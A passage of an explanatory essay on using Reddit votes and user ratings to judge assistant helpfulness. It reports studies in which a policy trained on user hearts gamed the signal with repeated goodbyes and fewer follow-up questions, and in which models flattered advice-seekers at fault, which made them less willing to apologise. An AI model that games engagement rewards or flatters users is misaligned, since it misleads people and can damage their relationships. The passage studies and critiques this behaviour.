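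The heart predictor was good at forecasting how real users would react. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained to earn hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals because users rarely react warmly to being refused.

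Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70B policy. All three used the same two reward models, one for helpfulness, based on expert annotators' comparisons, and one for safety. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
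|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness reward score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain at the higher weight is convincing. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

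The differences in helpfulness score are more informative than the 4% and 16% falls the paper reports. Those percentages have little meaning, because adding a constant to every score of such a reward model would change them without changing the win rates it predicts. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply that scores 0.07 higher should win about 52% of comparisons, and one that scores 0.25 higher should win about 56%. Annotators didn't compare the final versions, but if the reward model's estimates are right, the loss in helpfulness was negligible at the lower weight and noticeable at the higher one.

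Some of the new behaviour exploited the signal. Users often add a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy learned to say goodbye, sometimes turn after turn while the user was still chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. Replies at the higher weight included about 20,800 more farewells per million. If each had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. A warmer tone probably accounts for more. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

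Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated in general, but one still rose at the other's expense. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores. A goodbye would then earn the reward when the user is leaving but not in the middle of a conversation. A developer could treat Reddit votes the same way, but would need a separate helpfulness model, and training it would require many of the paid comparisons that the votes were supposed to replace.

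## People's judgements of Reddit answers beside assistant answers

People often prefer an assistant's answer to the one that Reddit voters ranked highest. The voters may still have ranked the Reddit answers well, because the assistant may have written a better answer than anyone in the thread. When experts compare a popular Reddit answer with a less popular one, they agree with the voters more than half the time. In personal conflicts, the voters may be better judges than the person who asked, since people tend to give high ratings to replies that take their side.

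### WebGPT against the top-voted answer

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. Nearly all their questions came from explainlikeimfive (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, their best model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons by paid annotators chose one, so Reddit votes did not affect the choice.

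The researchers then compared each of these answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to the same question. They removed WebGPT's citations, since Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired new contractors to judge the pairs with only brief instructions. WebGPT's answer won 69% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

Nakano and colleagues put more trust in another comparison, in which WebGPT won 56% of the time against answers that people had written using the same browser. In the Reddit comparison, the contractors could hardly check facts without references, and their instructions were so brief that it is hard to know what they judged by. They may also have guessed which answer came from Reddit, because WebGPT writes in a different style and some Reddit answers contained links. The contractors hadn't asked the questions themselves, and people who post on ELI5 usually want an original,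 simple explanation, not a summary of what is already on the web. Many ELI5 threads attract only a few low-effort answers, so the top-voted answer may have had little competition.

Earlier that year, the best model in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) won only 23% of its comparisons with the same kind of Reddit answer, according to Nakano and colleagues. The paper's annotators, mostly computer science graduate students, took about two minutes per pair and often didn't know the topic. The two studies used different judges, but better language models probably explain most of the change from 23% to 69%, and the quality of the voting on Reddit explains none of it.

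How often an assistant beats the top-voted Reddit answer depends on the assistant, the commenters and the voters. Suppose three people answer the home baker, their answers deserve 60, 40 and 20 points out of 100, and voters rank them in that order. An assistant whose reply deserves 50 points loses to the top answer, and a later assistant whose reply deserves 75 beats it, although the voters' ranking was correct in both cases. If they had voted at random, the top answer would deserve 40 points on average, and even the weaker assistant would usually win. To test the voters alone, judges have to compare two Reddit answers with each other.

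### What experts prefer

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, to compare answers to questions from ELI5 and AskHistorians. The experts compared a highly upvoted answer with one that had fewer upvotes for 65 questions, and with one from a version of GPT-3 for another 75. They made 260 judgements, explained each in writing, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

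| Field | Experts | Preferred the more upvoted of two Reddit answers | Preferred GPT-3 to the upvoted Reddit answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 76.7% | 53.3% |
| Physics | 2 | 50% | 65% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Economics | 2 | 60% | 90% |
| Law | 1 | 60% | 90% |
| Technology | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| History | 3 | 80% | 24.4% |
| Average of the fields | | 62.4% | 61.8% |

Xu and colleagues describe a slight preference for GPT-3 over popular Reddit answers, but this depends on how we average the experts' judgements. Their figure gives the single law expert's ten judgements as much weight as the historians' 45. If every judgement counts equally, GPT-3's share against popular Reddit answers falls to about 54%, while the more upvoted Reddit answer's share against the less upvoted one rises slightly, to 64%. So the experts had no clear preference between GPT-3 and popular Reddit answers,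 but they tended to agree with the voters about which Reddit answer was better.

With only 65 questions, the standard error on that agreement rate is about six percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from barely above chance to over 70%. The samples for single fields are too small to interpret much. The technology expert, for example, sided with the voters on four of ten questions.

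The experts also disagreed with each other. Xu and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, of between 0.40 (economics) and 0.65 (history). If the experts' choices were evenly split between the two answers, two experts would make the same choice in about 70% to 83% of pairs. Votes therefore probably predict an expert's choice less well than a second expert's choice would, but they contain some of the same information.

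To find out what the experts valued, Xu and colleagues read 50 of their explanations and 50 from WebGPT's annotators. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and treated completeness as decisive in 12, compared with 20 and 6 for the annotators. The annotators cared more about concise answers and specific details. In both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand. The two groups had judged different questions, so the subject matter may explain part of the difference.

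In one pair, somebody asks why people go bald on top but not at the sides. The Reddit commenter says the cause seems unsettled and describes one theory, about tension in the scalp. GPT-3 gives two causes, hormones and environmental factors such as sun exposure. The expert chose GPT-3's answer as more complete, but noted that both leave out genetics. A longer list of causes isn't necessarily more accurate, and the commenter was more open about the uncertainty.

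Experts still disagree about newer systems. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked long research reports from systems such as OpenAI's and Perplexity's by overall preference, and their agreement was only 55.0%. Xu and colleagues recommend asking about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately.

### Physicians' replies on AskDocs

A much-cited 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* compared a physician's reply with ChatGPT's reply to each of 195 questions from AskDocs, a subreddit where people ask for medical advice. Three clinicians rated the replies for quality of information and for empathy or bedside manner, and found ChatGPT's more empathic.

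In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) repeated the study with 1,454 people in the US, using the original replies to 65 of the questions. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers also varied what they told participants about who wrote the reply.

| Who wrote the reply | Who participants thought wrote it | Quality | Empathy | Trust |
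|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A physician | 4.19 | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | A chatbot | 3.94 | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| A physician | A physician | 3.22 | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| A physician | A chatbot | 3.10 | 2.33 | 2.76 |

ChatGPT's replies scored higher whether they were labelled as a chatbot's or a physician's. Replies also scored higher when participants believed a physician had written them, but this effect was much smaller. The estimate of the label's effect may be somewhat inaccurate, because Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't correctly recall the supposed author. Only 476 of the remaining participants had read a reply labelled as a chatbot's, compared with 978 for a physician's, so the exclusions may have affected the groups differently.

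Eleven research assistants, who didn't know that any replies came from a chatbot, rated the wording on a scale from 1 to 3. The largest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed, with scores of 2.42 for the physicians and 1.11 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's replies also contained more reassurance, validation and encouragement to follow up. These physicians were answering strangers for free, so their replies don't show how they write to their own patients.

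A warm reply can still fail to address the person's question. One 28-year-old was terrified after reading that people with an untreated narrowing of the aorta live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the figure covers people who never get treated, and that serious complications were unlikely so far. ChatGPT described the condition and its treatment, and recommended a cardiologist and perhaps a mental health professional, but never addressed the figure. Most participants could judge the tone of such replies but not their medical content.

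The comparison also favours the assistant because Ruben and colleagues left out replies that asked for more information, which occurred in 12 of the original 195 cases. This was reasonable, since such replies continue the conversation, but asking for more information may be the most helpful thing a physician can do in a reply.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports a similar test of newer assistants. In June 2025, researchers collected 50 recent AskDocs questions, each with the most upvoted reply from a user tagged as a physician. Four medical practitioners rated these replies beside replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers were trying out a rating method, and they explicitly don't treat the physicians' replies as a benchmark. Because they took the newest questions, some replies may have been the most upvoted with very few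 votes.

Assistants aren't always judged better outside Reddit either. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, found that physicians outperformed ChatGPT. Its three evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers in at least 98.6% of cases. Those answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'. When judges can identify the assistant so easily, their ratings may partly reflect what they think of assistants.

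Neither Ayers and colleagues nor Ruben and colleagues tested whether AskDocs voters favour the better of two physicians' replies, so their results don't show whether those votes would make good training labels.

### Assistants against the verdicts of r/AmITheAsshole

In the subreddit AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters give a verdict with reasons, and researchers usually take the top-voted comment as the community's judgement. The asker has an obvious stake in the answer that most voters don't share.

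Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, used these verdicts to measure "social sycophancy", which they define as protecting a user's self-image too much. They tested 11 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 2,000 posts whose authors the community had found at fault. For each behaviour, they calculated:

sycophancy score = share of model replies that show it − share of top-voted human replies that show it

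On average, the models validated the poster's feelings 50 percentage points more often than the top-voted comments did, gave indirect advice 57 points more often, and accepted the poster's framing 34 points more often. In one post, someone wants to be paid for looking after a sibling for a week. The top comment tells the poster to imagine how hard it must be for the parents, while GPT-4o replies that it is understandable to feel upset.

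Validation isn't always a mistake, since a friend might accept that somebody is upset and still tell them they were wrong. In a stricter test, the same group asked the models only for a verdict, and on average the models cleared the poster in 51% of these cases. The researchers compare this with 0% for people, but that figure is 0% because they chose posts where the community had found the poster at fault. Individual Redditors must disagree with the community's verdict fairly often.

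A model may disagree with Reddit because it has different moral standards. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the community had judged not to be at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent standards should not clear both people. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of the pairs, with rates from 15% for Claude and Gemini to 68% for the smallest Llama model. GPT-5 cleared both in 22%.

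This is better evidence of flattery than disagreement with Reddit is, but it has weaknesses. The models could only say whether the poster was at fault, while Redditors can also decide that nobody was. GPT-4o may also have made the wrongdoers seem more sympathetic in the rewritten stories than they deserved. The tested models are now fairly old. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) also reports that results can depend on whether researchers use a chat interface or the programming interface.

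The human replies can also serve as training data without making the model write like a Redditor. Cheng and colleagues took pairs of replies by language models, one validating and one not. They labelled the validating reply as preferred if the human reply to the same post was validating, and the non-validating reply as preferred if it wasn't. They then trained an 8B Llama model on these pairs with DPO.

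On unseen posts where the poster was at fault, the trained model validated the poster 3 percentage points less often than the top-voted comments did, while the original model had done so 58 points more often. Similar training to make the model question the poster's framing didn't work. Cheng and colleagues checked the quality of the replies with the reward model ArmoRM but didn't ask people which version they found more helpful. Still, the experiment suggests a way to use a community's judgement of when to disagree while leaving the wording to the assistant.

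### How people rate flattering replies

Ordinary preference data may encourage flattery a little. For 1,445 requests for advice in three preference datasets, Cheng and colleagues found validation in 38% of the preferred replies and 33% of the rejected ones. In a sample from HH-RLHF, the rates were 5% and 4%. Both differences are statistically significant but small, so they seem unlikely to explain the models' behaviour by themselves, though training can amplify a small advantage.

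The same group tested the effect on users more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which reports three studies with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined they had written an AmITheAsshole post whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong. They read either GPT-4o's reply, which took the author's side, or a version that followed the community's reasoning. One of these two studies also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third study, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

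The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a flattering reply than after a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, human or AI label | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
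| Would ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the flattering replies as better and became less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, and people who think an opinion is neutral have little reason to seek another.

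The studies with imagined conflicts are good evidence that users can rate bad advice highly, if we accept the community's verdicts. Participants didn't know those verdicts. The conflicts also weren't their own, so they may have found it easier to change their minds than the real posters would have.

The study of people's own conflicts is more realistic but harder to interpret. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat it as the opposite. Nobody had judged who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right, and the critical chatbot may have talked them into an apology they didn't owe. The study shows that a chatbot can move people's opinion of their own behaviour by about a point, but not that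 the critical chatbot gave better advice.

None of the studies included a balanced reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral replies as agreement. But an assistant could recognise that somebody is hurt, describe how the other person may see things, and suggest an apology. Users might rate that reply as highly as the flattering one, in which case the conflict between what they like and what helps them would be smaller than these results suggest.

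### Whose judgement should define "helpful"?

For the baker, it hardly matters in the end who judges the answer. The voters, the baker and an expert may disagree about an explanation at first, but if the next loaf rises, they all have good reason to call the advice helpful. Advice about a quarrel with a sister has no such test, and a reply may make the user feel better while prolonging the quarrel.

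The best reason to trust a community's judgement is that its members have no stake in the quarrel. They can take the other person's side, and if one commenter misses something, another may point it out. They have also read many similar stories, so they may recognise an excuse that the poster doesn't. The models that cleared both people in a conflict were in effect agreeing with whoever was typing, which a community's verdict can reveal but a user's rating can't.

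But the voters hear only one person's account, and they don't have to live with the result. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT paper, cites a finding that AmITheAsshole clears posters disproportionately often, as well as complaints that its users are too harsh. The subreddit's norms are also largely American. The later paper in *Science* reports similar results using crowdworkers' judgements instead of Reddit's, so the models' leniency isn't only due to the subreddit's customs. Even so, a correct verdict about blame may not help someone who needs to know what to write to her sister.

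The user knows much more about her own life, including what her sister said ten years ago, what she has already tried, and whether she wants a verdict, practical advice or some comfort before she decides. If she asks for comfort, an assistant that insists on judging her has failed to do what she asked. Adults should arguably also decide for themselves which advice is useful, particularly since a company or a crowd of strangers may well be wrong about what is good for them. When she asks about dense bread or a confusing tax form, her rating is probably the best evidence available of whether the reply made sense to her.

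A user's rating is less reliable when the reply is about her own conduct. Participants in the flattery experiments couldn't tell that the chatbot was designed to agree with them, so their high ratings don't show that they would have chosen such a chatbot if they had known. Defining "helpful" by the user's longer-term interest would account for this. People often ask for advice to find out what they have overlooked, and a reply that annoys someone at first may be one she is glad of a month later. For these reasons, Cheng and colleagues argue that developers should train for longer-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction.

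This is probably the best definition in principle, but it's the hardest to measure. A developer would have to ask users again after weeks or months, when few would answer and many other things would have affected the outcome. Someone would also have to decide which outcomes count. An apology may repair a friendship, but it could also draw a person back into an abusive relationship, and making amends may benefit the other person more than the user. The *Science* experiments measured people's intentions right after they read a reply or chatted, but not whether they apologised or were later glad they had.
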